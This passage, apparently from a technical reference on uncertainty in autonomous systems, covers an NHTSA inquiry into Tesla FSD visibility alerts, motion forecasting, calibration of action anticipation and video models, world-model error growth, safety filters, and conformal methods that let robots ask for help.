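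These requests are about separate events that a single confidence value could combine. The software can correctly report that the camera is degraded now, with well-calibrated confidence, when the driver no longer has time to act. At 30 metres per second, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 30 metres. A useful alert needs the probability that visibility will become inadequate soon enough to affect the driver.

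The request for false alarms matters because a more sensitive detector usually raises more of them. Suppose dangerous glare occurs in one of every thousand minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, and drivers might learn to ignore them. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. NHTSA asks Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

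Other requests concern what Tesla knew and what it told drivers. The regulator wants everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. It also asks whether FSD can do what public statements claim, including a Tesla post saying it can drive in whiteout conditions and one by Musk saying it can operate in all conditions.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but it asked for six more weeks on eight requests, saying it needed the time to find and compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. Those requests cover subjects including the crash details, the alert thresholds and the trade-offs involved in reducing false alarms. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026)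 still described the engineering analysis as under way.

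## Uncertainty about what will happen next

A car's cameras may show a pedestrian at a crossing clearly enough to locate her to within centimetres, but she may still either cross or wait. Sharper images would not show which she will do. If her posture and gaze don't indicate it either, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Waiting a second removes it, because the cameras then show whether she has stepped off the kerb.

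Motion forecasting predicts where people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Suppose that in two seconds the pedestrian will be 2.8 m into the road if she crosses and still at the kerb if she waits, and that both are equally likely. A network that outputs a single position x, with squared distance as its training loss, has an expected loss of

0.5 × x² + 0.5 × (2.8 − x)²

This is smallest at x = 1.4 m, in the middle of the lane, where she won't be in either case. Adding a variance does not solve the problem. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 1.4 m gives a 28% probability that she will be between 1 and 2 m from the kerb. If her position varies by only about 20 cm around each outcome, the true probability is about 1 in 60,000.

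A forecaster therefore has to represent the outcomes separately. One common form is a mixture:

p(y) = Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

Each Gaussian N describes the position y under one possible future k, and πₖ is the probability of that future. Other forecasters generate many sample paths and use the share in which she crosses as the probability that she will cross.

Benchmarks often score a forecaster by the distance between the true path and the closest of its predicted paths. If a forecaster predicts one path where a pedestrian crosses and one where she waits, it scores equally well whether it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Braking decisions depend on those probabilities, so engineers have to check them separately, for example with the Brier score for the event "the pedestrian crosses within two seconds".

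### Anticipating a person's next action

Action anticipation means predicting a person's next action from video that ends before the action begins. A robot working beside someone could use such a prediction to stay out of the way or fetch a tool. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, an older lightweight model, on two collections of first-person kitchen video. EGTEA Gaze+ has about 10,000 labelled actions and EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has more than 90,000. The model ran five times on each test clip, with some randomness in its output, and produced ten ranked guesses each time.

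They combined the five lists in three ways:

- Consistency takes the most common action at each rank and uses the share of runs that agree as its confidence. If "close fridge" comes first in three of the five runs, its confidence is 0.6.
- Confidence weighting does the same, but weights each vote by the confidence the model stated for that guess.
- Pairwise ranking, or PairRank, counts how often each action ranks above each other action. It then fits a score s for every action, such that a ranks above b with probability exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))). A softmax turns the scores into confidences that sum to 1.

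The table compares them with a single run.

| Dataset and method | Top guess right | True action among the ten | ECE, top guess | ECE, set of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+, PairRank | 15.1% | 48.7% | 0.698 | 0.387 |
| EGTEA Gaze+, consistency | 16.2% | 40.1% | 0.601 | 0.027 |
| EGTEA Gaze+, confidence weighting | 16.2% | 40.3% | 0.618 | 0.101 |
| EGTEA Gaze+, single run | 16.0% | 42.5% | 0.240 | 0.322 |
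| EPIC-KITCHENS-100, PairRank | 2.6% | 12.4% | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100, consistency | 3.0% | 11.4% | 0.598 | 0.232 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100, confidence weighting | 3.1% | 11.1% | 0.626 | 0.273 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100, single run | 2.6% | 12.2% | 0.250 | 0.022 |

All the methods were badly overconfident about their top guesses, and combining runs made this worse. PairRank's top guesses on EGTEA Gaze+ were right 15% of the time, but their average confidence was about 0.85 if the method was overconfident at every confidence level.

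Agreement between runs measures how stable the model's answer is, not how likely the person is to do what the model predicts. Suppose someone at an open fridge will take a bottle with probability 0.55 and close the door with probability 0.45. A model that estimated these probabilities correctly and always listed the more likely action first would put "take bottle" first in all five runs. Consistency would then give that action a confidence of 1 instead of 0.55. PairRank has a similar flaw, because when one action ranks above every other in all the runs, its best-fitting score is infinite.

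### Calibrating a set of guesses

A robot that can prepare for several actions needs the probability that its set of guesses contains the true action. Du and colleagues define a set's confidence as the average confidence of its guesses, and compare that with how often the set contains the true action.

This definition does not suit PairRank. Its confidences sum to at most 1, so their average over ten guesses cannot exceed 0.1, however good the set is. On EGTEA Gaze+ the set contained the true action 48.7% of the time, and 0.487 − 0.1 gives the reported ECE of 0.387. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100 the figure was 12.4%, which happens to be close to 0.1, so PairRank appears well calibrated there. If only one action can come next, the probability that the set contains it is the sum of the ten actions' probabilities. For PairRank that sum would be close to 1 on both datasets, far above the share of cases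 in which the set contained the true action.

The definition may also explain why PairRank's ECE on EGTEA Gaze+ was lowest for sets of three or four guesses. As a set grows, PairRank's average confidence falls roughly as 1 divided by the number of guesses, while the chance of including the true action rises. The two must cross at some set size, and the ECE will be low near that size even if the confidences carry no information about individual clips.

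Although PairRank had the worst calibration for the top guess, Du and colleagues found that it separated right guesses from wrong ones better than the other methods. They simulated a robot that acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. As they raised the threshold, PairRank's accuracy stayed higher than the other methods', and the share of guesses the robot acted on fell faster. A score can rank cases well even when its values are wrong, as predictor B's did in the opening section.

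The evidence for better separation is weaker than it looks because the comparison uses the same threshold for every method. At the same threshold, different methods act on different shares of cases, and a method that acts less often can be more accurate for that reason alone. It would be fairer to compare the methods when each acts on the same share of cases.

An example in the paper shows how much the choice of method can matter. With five candidates and a threshold of 0.39, consistency kept three actions, including the correct one, "close fridge". Confidence weighting kept only the correct action, PairRank kept only "remove food", which was wrong, and the single run kept nothing. A robot that asked the person to confirm would have behaved differently in each case, though the study did not use a robot.

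### Uncertainty in generated video

A generative video model predicts whole images instead of a path or a label. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" on a beach and produced Albert Einstein. The paper's method, S-QUBED, estimates uncertainty from a model's outputs alone and tries to separate uncertainty due to a vague prompt from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge.

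S-QUBED treats generation as two steps. The prompt ℓ leads to a detailed description z, and the description leads to the video v. The description is a latent variable, meaning one that the user does not see. Many video systems do something similar, using a language model to expand a short prompt before generating anything. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. A language model writes ten detailed descriptions that fit the prompt.
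2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, or list of numbers. S-QUBED fits a distribution to the embeddings and computes its entropy, h(Z | ℓ), which represents the vagueness of the prompt.
3. The video model generates ten videos from each description. S-QUBED embeds these as well, computes the entropy for each description and averages the results. This average, h(V | Z), represents the model's lack of knowledge.
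4. The sum of the two is the total uncertainty.

The prompt "a cat doing something" leads to more varied descriptions than "a cat napping", so its first term is larger. The second term should be large when a model trained only on cats and dogs is asked to show a lion. Even with a precise description, the model may produce a large cat in one video and a cat that barks in the next.

S-QUBED separates the two kinds of uncertainty imperfectly. The description "a woman stands at the kerb, looking at the traffic" leaves open whether she crosses or waits. A good model should generate both outcomes, but S-QUBED would count the difference between them as lack of knowledge. The method also misses consistent mistakes. If a model produced Albert Einstein in every video, the videos would be similar and the estimated lack of knowledge would be small.

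The formula for the total also has a problem. By the chain rule of entropy, h(Z | ℓ) + h(V | Z) is the joint entropy of the description and the video. It equals the entropy of the video alone only if the description can be determined from the video. In a simplified case, two equally likely descriptions, one with "sofa" and the other with "couch", always lead to the same video. The sum is then 1 bit, although there is no uncertainty about the video.

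### Correlation with accuracy is not calibration

To test S-QUBED, Mei and colleagues compared its uncertainty with the accuracy of videos from Cosmos-Predict2, an open model. They measured accuracy by the similarity between the generated video and the real one, using CLIP, a network that compares images by meaning. Their main score is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

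The evaluation compares each pair of prompts to see whether the one with higher uncertainty also has higher accuracy. Useful uncertainty estimates should correlate negatively with accuracy, ideally at −1.

The total uncertainty was negatively correlated with accuracy at the 99% significance level on the Panda-70M dataset, but only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M, short of the conventional 95%. The researchers also tested each part of the uncertainty, vagueness and lack of knowledge, on prompts for which the other part was close to zero. The significance level for vagueness was 94.5% on Panda-70M and 92.3% on VidGen-1M, and for lack of knowledge it was 98.3% and 91.7%. These levels describe how surprising the results would be if there were no correlation, not how strong the correlation is, and even a weak correlation can reach 99% with enough prompts.

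The choice of accuracy measure may also favour the method. Mei and colleagues tried four measures on ten prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, and chose CLIP similarity because it was the only one that correlated significantly with the ranking. Similarity in meaning is a sensible measure for this task, but they chose it for its correlation with vagueness, a relationship that S-QUBED was later supposed to demonstrate.

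Mei and colleagues describe a significant negative correlation as calibration, but it does not meet the definition used in this reference. Any transformation that preserves the order of the uncertainty values, such as doubling them, would leave the correlation τ unchanged. Like AUROC, τ measures how well the values rank cases. An entropy of 3 does not correspond to a frequency that an engineer could check, so a user cannot use it to judge how likely a video is to be wrong. Mei and colleagues argue that ECE does not suit video because it needs answers that are either right or wrong, whereas video errors vary continuously.

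*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, avoids this problem by setting an error limit. It defines a small part of a generated video as accurate if its compressed representation lies within a distance ε of the real video's. The paper's method, C³, trains a small network to estimate the probability that each part is accurate, using the video model's internal features. The training loss can be the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the estimated probability equals the true one. One version of C³ uses a fixed ε, and another lets the user choose it.

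Mei, Yin and colleagues trained C³ on recordings of robot arms, with the robot's actions as input. C³ had an ECE of 0.073 on DROID, a large and varied dataset. They then recorded 50 new trajectories with a physical WidowX arm under unfamiliar conditions, such as different lighting, extra objects or a towel attached to the gripper. C³ had an ECE of 0.10 on these trajectories. Its heatmaps also marked invented objects as uncertain, including a carrot that appeared in the gripper.

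The networks were well calibrated but did not separate accurate parts of the videos from inaccurate ones well. On the Bridge dataset, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 for the version with a fixed limit and −0.172 for the adjustable one. Most parts of these videos had small errors, so a network could achieve a low ECE largely by learning how often parts are accurate overall. Generating several videos and measuring their variance ranked errors slightly better in one comparison (a correlation of 0.42, against −0.36 for C³, which is negative because C³ measures confidence), but took much more computation.

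A robot would also need to convert these probabilities into probabilities of events, such as a cup falling. The confidence that each image patch is accurate does not give the probability of an event, because errors in neighbouring patches occur together. In the physical experiment, the robot supplied recordings for comparison and did not use the confidence to choose its actions.

### How errors grow in imagined futures

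A world model predicts what a robot would observe after a given action. A planner can use one to try out actions without moving the robot, and some policies generate the predicted observations and the motor commands together. To look several steps ahead, the world model takes its own prediction as the input for the next step, so errors accumulate. If each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after n steps is

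e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If each step adds an error of 1 mm (e = 1 mm) and existing errors don't grow (L = 1), the error after 50 steps is 5 cm. If existing errors grow by 10% per step (L = 1.1), the error is 1.6 cm after 10 steps and 1.16 m after 50. Contact with objects can make L large, because a gripper that is a millimetre off may miss an edge and leave the object where it was. Accumulated errors may also take the model to states unlike any in its training data, where each new step adds a larger error.

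Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this growth for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using simulated data. They trained world models to predict 8, 32 or an adaptive number of steps ahead. The adaptive method used five prediction heads, small networks that share most of their computation, and stopped each predicted sequence when their predictions differed too much. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in standard deviations of the measured quantities.

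| Steps predicted in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The model trained on 8 steps was the most accurate over 32 steps and the least accurate over 160. A model that does best in a short test can therefore do worse in long plans. The adaptive method was best over 160 steps, and it needed 72% fewer imagined steps to match the accuracy of 32-step training.

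### Why planners find a model's mistakes

A planner that picks the action with the best predicted result favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average, but the chosen plan will still be worth 10. Better optimisation can make the problem worse, because a planner that searches more plans will find larger overestimates.

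Ensembles have been a common remedy since 2018, when Kurtland Chua and colleagues used one in a planner called PETS. Each network in the ensemble predicted a distribution over the next state. The planner used different networks to simulate many possible futures and chose the actions with the best average result, so a mistake in one network mattered less if the others did not share it.

Later methods often subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward:

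penalised reward = r − λu

Here u is the ensemble's disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the planner still exploits the model's mistakes, and if it is too large, the robot avoids anything missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) use the ensemble's average as the prediction and its variance as u. They aim to train a policy from recorded data alone, so the robot cannot correct the model by trying things out.

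Li, Krause and Hutter report that such a policy can outperform, on real robots, the policy that collected the data, according to Zymla and colleagues. Zymla and colleagues had to rebuild the method for their tests because the released code did not include training from recorded data alone and no dataset was available. In their simulations, adding a penalty for disagreement closed the gap between a policy's imagined results and its results in the simulator.

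The amount of disagreement depends partly on how the model is set up. Zymla and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout. At the end of an initial training phase, the disagreement between predictions two steps ahead was 0.083 when dropout switched off 10% of the units and 0.385 when it switched off 80%. A disagreement of 0.1 therefore does not mean a 10% chance of error, and a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

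### Filtering out dangerous actions

A safety filter checks each action that a person or policy proposes, and substitutes a safer one when the proposed action would make failure unavoidable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter, called UNISafe, on a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state z. If ℓ(z) is negative when a failure has occurred and positive otherwise, the safety value of a state is, in its basic form:

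V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(next z) that any action can achieve }

A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter learns V and a fallback policy from futures predicted by a world model, so a mistake in the world model can make a dangerous action look safe. In one simulated task, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area, and the world model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe position.

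Once that has happened, the imagined state looks ordinary, so a test for unfamiliar states may not detect the mistake. UNISafe instead checks the transition from the current state and action to the next state. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much an ensemble disagrees when predicting the next latent state, using an entropy decomposition like the one in the opening section. It treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure. In another version of the car task, with no failures in the training data, UNISafe classed 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 44% for a method that judged only how familiar the imagined state was.

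Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction on whole trajectories. For each of 30 recorded trajectories in their physical experiment, they found the level that 90% of the disagreement values stayed below, then used the 28th smallest level as the threshold. If a new trajectory resembles the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but it does not give the probability that the filter will catch a dangerous action or that the robot will avoid failure.

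In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating aleatoric uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

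The last version had the lowest failure rate, but it often stopped the robot from finishing. UNISafe itself overrode about 38% of the policy's actions. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a disagreement penalty, and it failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26% but raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1% to 33%.

The physical test used a Franka arm playing Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. The world model learned from 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With the filter that accounted only for labelled failures, the tower fell in 82% of the replays. With UNISafe it fell in 8% (4 of 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 19%).

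This is strong evidence that the disagreement signal helped on these sequences, since both filters learned from the same recordings. But every sequence in the test had originally ended in failure, so the replays do not measure how often the filter interrupts safe play. The blocks were also arranged the same way throughout, apart from small differences in position, and Seo and colleagues say the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different arrangement.

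UNISafe can also halt the robot when even the fallback action produces too much disagreement. In the Jenga setup, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. But Seo and colleagues acknowledge that low disagreement does not guarantee a correct prediction. Each network in the ensemble also predicts the next state with a single Gaussian, which is a poor fit when the same push might either topple the tower or leave it standing.

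## Unclear instructions and robots that ask for help

When an instruction is unclear, a robot can ask the person what they meant. Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl stand on the counter. The person probably has one bowl in mind, but the instruction does not identify it. This is ambiguity of intent, where more than one reading fits both the words and the scene, and only the speaker knows which is right. A confidence of 0.6 in the plastic bowl means a 0.6 probability that the person meant that bowl.

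The same request can raise two other doubts, which need different remedies.

| Source of doubt | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Two bowls are in view | A question to the person |
| Perception | The kettle may be hiding a bowl | Another look |
| Skill | The gripper slips off wide rims | A demonstration, or a person doing the lifting |

If a robot asks "which bowl?" when its gripper slips off both of them, it will get an answer and still fail.

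Whether a request is ambiguous also depends on what the robot assumes about the speaker. Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the speaker knows that metal can damage a microwave or start a fire, they almost certainly mean the plastic bowl. If the metal bowl were ceramic instead, the same request would be ambiguous.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

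*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, the thresholding method from the opening section, to decide when a robot should ask for help. Many later systems build on KnowNo or are compared with it.

1. A language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D.
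2. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The language model chooses the correct letter, and the software reads the probability of each letter.
4. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold set on held-out tasks.
5. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Scoring single letters instead of whole sentences avoids two problems. A sentence's probability tends to fall as it gets longer, and two sentences that mean the same thing split probability between them. For example, "Open the microwave and put the bowl in" would take probability from "put the bowl in the microwave after opening it", even though the robot has nothing to ask about.

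To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues labelled 400 tasks with the right option and gave each task the usual conformal score, one minus that option's probability. They wanted the success rate to reach its target for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn, which requires a safety margin. For a target of 85%, the software has to calibrate for about 89%, so the threshold is the 357th lowest of the 400 scores. If that score is 0.80, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

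| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| A: plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B: metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| C: plastic bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D: metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Response | Ask: A or B? | Do A |

A stricter target uses a higher score. With a score of 0.92, the robot would keep options with a probability of at least 0.08, and the first question would also have to include E.

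Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
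|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than Simple Set to reach the same share of correct plans. KnowNo still asked for help in most trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous.

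### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees how often the robot's plan is right. In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of trials, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The proof extends the guarantee to task completion by assuming that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out each step. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the text given to the language model won't show that the instruction is ambiguous.

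The proof also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that people answer faithfully. It does not require the language model to generate the right action. When A to D are all wrong, E is the correct option, and the person supplies the action if E passes the threshold.

The method also doesn't require good probabilities. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options labelled D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% in a test without the robot. The help rate rose to 86%, because a poorer model needs a looser threshold, which lets more options through.

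The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, so it doesn't give the chance that the robot is right when it acts without asking. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, measured this separately on 200 household requests, many involving safety. KnowNo's options included the intended action 84.5% of the time, close to the 85% target, but when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time.

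### Introspective planning

Liang and colleagues also found that KnowNo asked questions about 51.3% of the requests that were already clear. Their remedy, introspective planning, improves the language model's reasoning before applying the threshold. For each of 400 example tasks, a person marks the valid options and a language model explains why they are valid. For each new request, the software retrieves the three examples with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the request in the same way.

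The model can name the valid options directly, or conformal prediction can select them from its probabilities. All the versions below used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model.

| Method | Intended action among the options | Asked | Asked when the request was clear | Wrong when it did not ask | Listed exactly the valid options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
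| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

The explanations removed most unnecessary questions without lowering the success rate. More surprisingly, the direct version, which has no guarantee, did better on every measure of accuracy than the version with a guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and assurance.

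The trade-off looks weaker on inspection. A success rate of 96.5% on 200 test requests has a 95% interval of roughly 93% to 98%, if new requests resemble the tested ones. The conformal guarantee depends on the same condition, so it offers no extra protection against unfamiliar requests. Its main advantage is that a user can choose the target. The conformal version also assumes only one option is right, which does not suit a request such as "bring me a soda" when any soda will do. Liang and colleagues tried a version that allowed several right options, but it let too many options through.

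### Asking a question or asking for a demonstration

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever plan the person chooses. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, starts from movements instead of written plans. The robot's policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts what the cameras would record after each. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above". A second vision-language model, the verifier, assigns each option a probability, and conformal prediction selects the options to keep.

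The surviving options determine what the robot does:

- If one action survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again.
- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to correct its movements by remote control. These corrections train a small network that adjusts the policy's commands.

The verifier tends to be overconfident when all the proposed movements look alike. Suppose a person asks for the block to go into the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten sequences put it in the right-hand hole. A verifier asked to choose from the list will strongly favour that hole, although the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the verifier list possible intentions θ first and combine them:

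P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction), summed over the intentions θ

Suppose the verifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to right-handedness and 0.95 to the correct choice under each intention. The right-hand hole then gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" gets the other 0.41. If both pass the threshold, the robot asks. If the answer is "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a demonstration.

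Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that placed a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. They calibrated the method with 80 scene-instruction pairs, half of them ambiguous. The table shows how often the robot achieved the intended outcome. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

| Version | Cup, clear request | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear request | Block, ambiguous |
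|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated verifier with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

For clear requests, most of the gain came from choosing among the proposed movements. For ambiguous requests, asking questions and training on corrections also helped, each adding 15 percentage points in both tasks. The size of each gain is uncertain because, with 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%.

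The final version averaged 85% on the cup task. Yuan and colleagues present this as support for their guarantee, which also had a target of 85%, but the two figures measure different things. The guarantee concerns whether the surviving options include all the correct ones, so a justified request for a demonstration counts as correct, while the success rate counts only outcomes that the robot achieved. The final version averaged 72.5% on the block task and 67.5% in simulation, where, according to Yuan and colleagues, the world model predicted precise contact poorly. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are right.

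The rule can also lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose the request is clear but the verifier is uncertain whether the arm can insert the block. "Right-hand hole" and "none of the above" both remain as options, so the robot asks the person, who has no information that would settle the question.

### Finding the object a phrase refers to

A robot can ask a useful question about bowls only if it can identify the bowls in view. Visual grounding is the task of finding the object that a phrase refers to, and its uncertainty is the probability that a given region of the image matches the phrase. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up disinfectant when asked for hairspray.

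Many of the best vision-language models are black boxes that return an answer without usable probabilities. Zhang, Hu and colleagues object to relying on a model's stated confidence, because it comes from the same network as the answer and may share its bias. Their method instead uses the model's record on similar cases. It gives each case in a labelled collection of images and phrases a weight, which is high only if the phrase, the image and the match between them all resemble the new case. It then estimates how often the model's judgement was right among the highly weighted cases.

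In a simplified version, suppose the model marked a region as a match in nine similar cases and was right in five. The estimated probability of a match is 5/9, or 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With 50 right out of 90, the estimate would be the same, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.05. Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat the uncertainty that shrinks with more cases as epistemic. They call the remaining inconsistency aleatoric, though a better vision-language model might remove much of it.

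Tests of the method used RefCOCO, a standard collection of images with phrases that refer to objects in them. On one test set, the method raised the share of correct first choices by Molmo, an open model, from 78.3% to 79.6%. A score for how well the confidence ranked the candidates rose much more, from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100, so the lookup mainly helps identify which answers to doubt.

A simpler alternative is to run the model on several altered copies of the input and measure how much its answers agree. With three copies, this ranked Qwen2.5-VL's answers better than the lookup did (87.9 against 86.0 on one test set and 74.6 against 71.6 on another), although it needed more runs of a large model. Combining the two methods scored 91.6 and 80.4, respectively. The model's own behaviour therefore helps identify its errors, despite the shared bias.

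The lookup also depends on relevant stored cases. When the cases came from RoboRefIt, a robotics dataset, Molmo's ranking score on the same RefCOCO test set was 69.3, no better than without the method. With a small but varied collection of everyday photographs, the score was 74.8. For an unusual workshop or kitchen, engineers would probably need to label some examples from that setting.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then gave a Fetch robot requests such as "pick all medical objects" in ten scenes with seven objects each. The robot could ask a question, grasp an object or clear an obstacle. If something blocked an object, the robot removed the obstruction before asking anyone to confirm the object, because it could not see the object well enough for the answer to be reliable. The table shows failures over 70 trials per method.

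| Method | Wrong object for the request | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 choosing actions itself | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 with the same perception software as the methods below | 28 | 3 |
| Uncertainty estimate with a planner | 8 | 2 |
| Uncertainty estimate with a threshold, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 |
| Uncertainty estimate with a threshold, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 |

Better perception software alone did not help GPT-5.1, which often committed to an object too early. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) was calculated as if the 70 trials were independent. Seven objects share each scene, and one misread request can spoil several of them, but the difference is still large.

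The last two rows are the most useful for judging the effect of the questions themselves. These versions used the same uncertainty estimate and threshold and differed only in the model that wrote the questions, yet one failed 11 times and the other twice. Success therefore depended a good deal on what the robot asked, as well as on when it asked.

### Whether asking is always safe

Asking a person for help is cautious only if the person can spare the attention and answers correctly and in time, and if the question is about what the robot is actually unsure of. Engineers often treat asking as the cautious choice by default.

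The effort of helping a robot is easy to undercount. Yuan and colleagues measured it as the share of a trial's time steps in which someone intervened. On the cup task, this share was 0.06 with their method, 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. But they counted a question as one step, however long the person took to read it, look up and reply. This may be fair for an operator already at the controls, but a person cooking in the next room has to stop what they are doing, and might soon prefer to do the task themselves. KnowNo's definition of minimal help has a similar gap, since it minimises the average number of remaining options, not the number of interruptions.

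Wrong answers reduce the success rate directly. If a method without human error succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, asks in a share h of tasks and gets a wrong answer in a share w of those, then

P(right plan) ≥ 1 − ε − h × w

With the kitchen figures (a target of 85% and a help rate of 67%), one wrong answer in ten would lower the guaranteed rate to about 78%. This reduction grows as the robot asks more often, so a robot that asks about everything is only as reliable as the person's answers. A correct answer can also mislead the robot. For example, when the person and the robot face each other across a table, "the left one" could mean either bowl.

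Follow-up questions help less than they seem to if the person has misunderstood. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a robot that updates its belief after each reply as if the replies were independent, given the true target. A person who takes "container" to mean only boxes will probably do so twice, and the robot will count one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence. The researchers recognised this problem for repeated camera views, which they combine with a moving average instead.

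The scene may change before the robot receives an answer. If there is a 10% chance each second that someone moves the mug, as in the earlier example, the chance that it stays on the counter through a ten-second wait is only 35%. Waiting can also cause harm. A robot can safely stand beside a cold microwave for a minute, but not while holding a pan over a lit hob.

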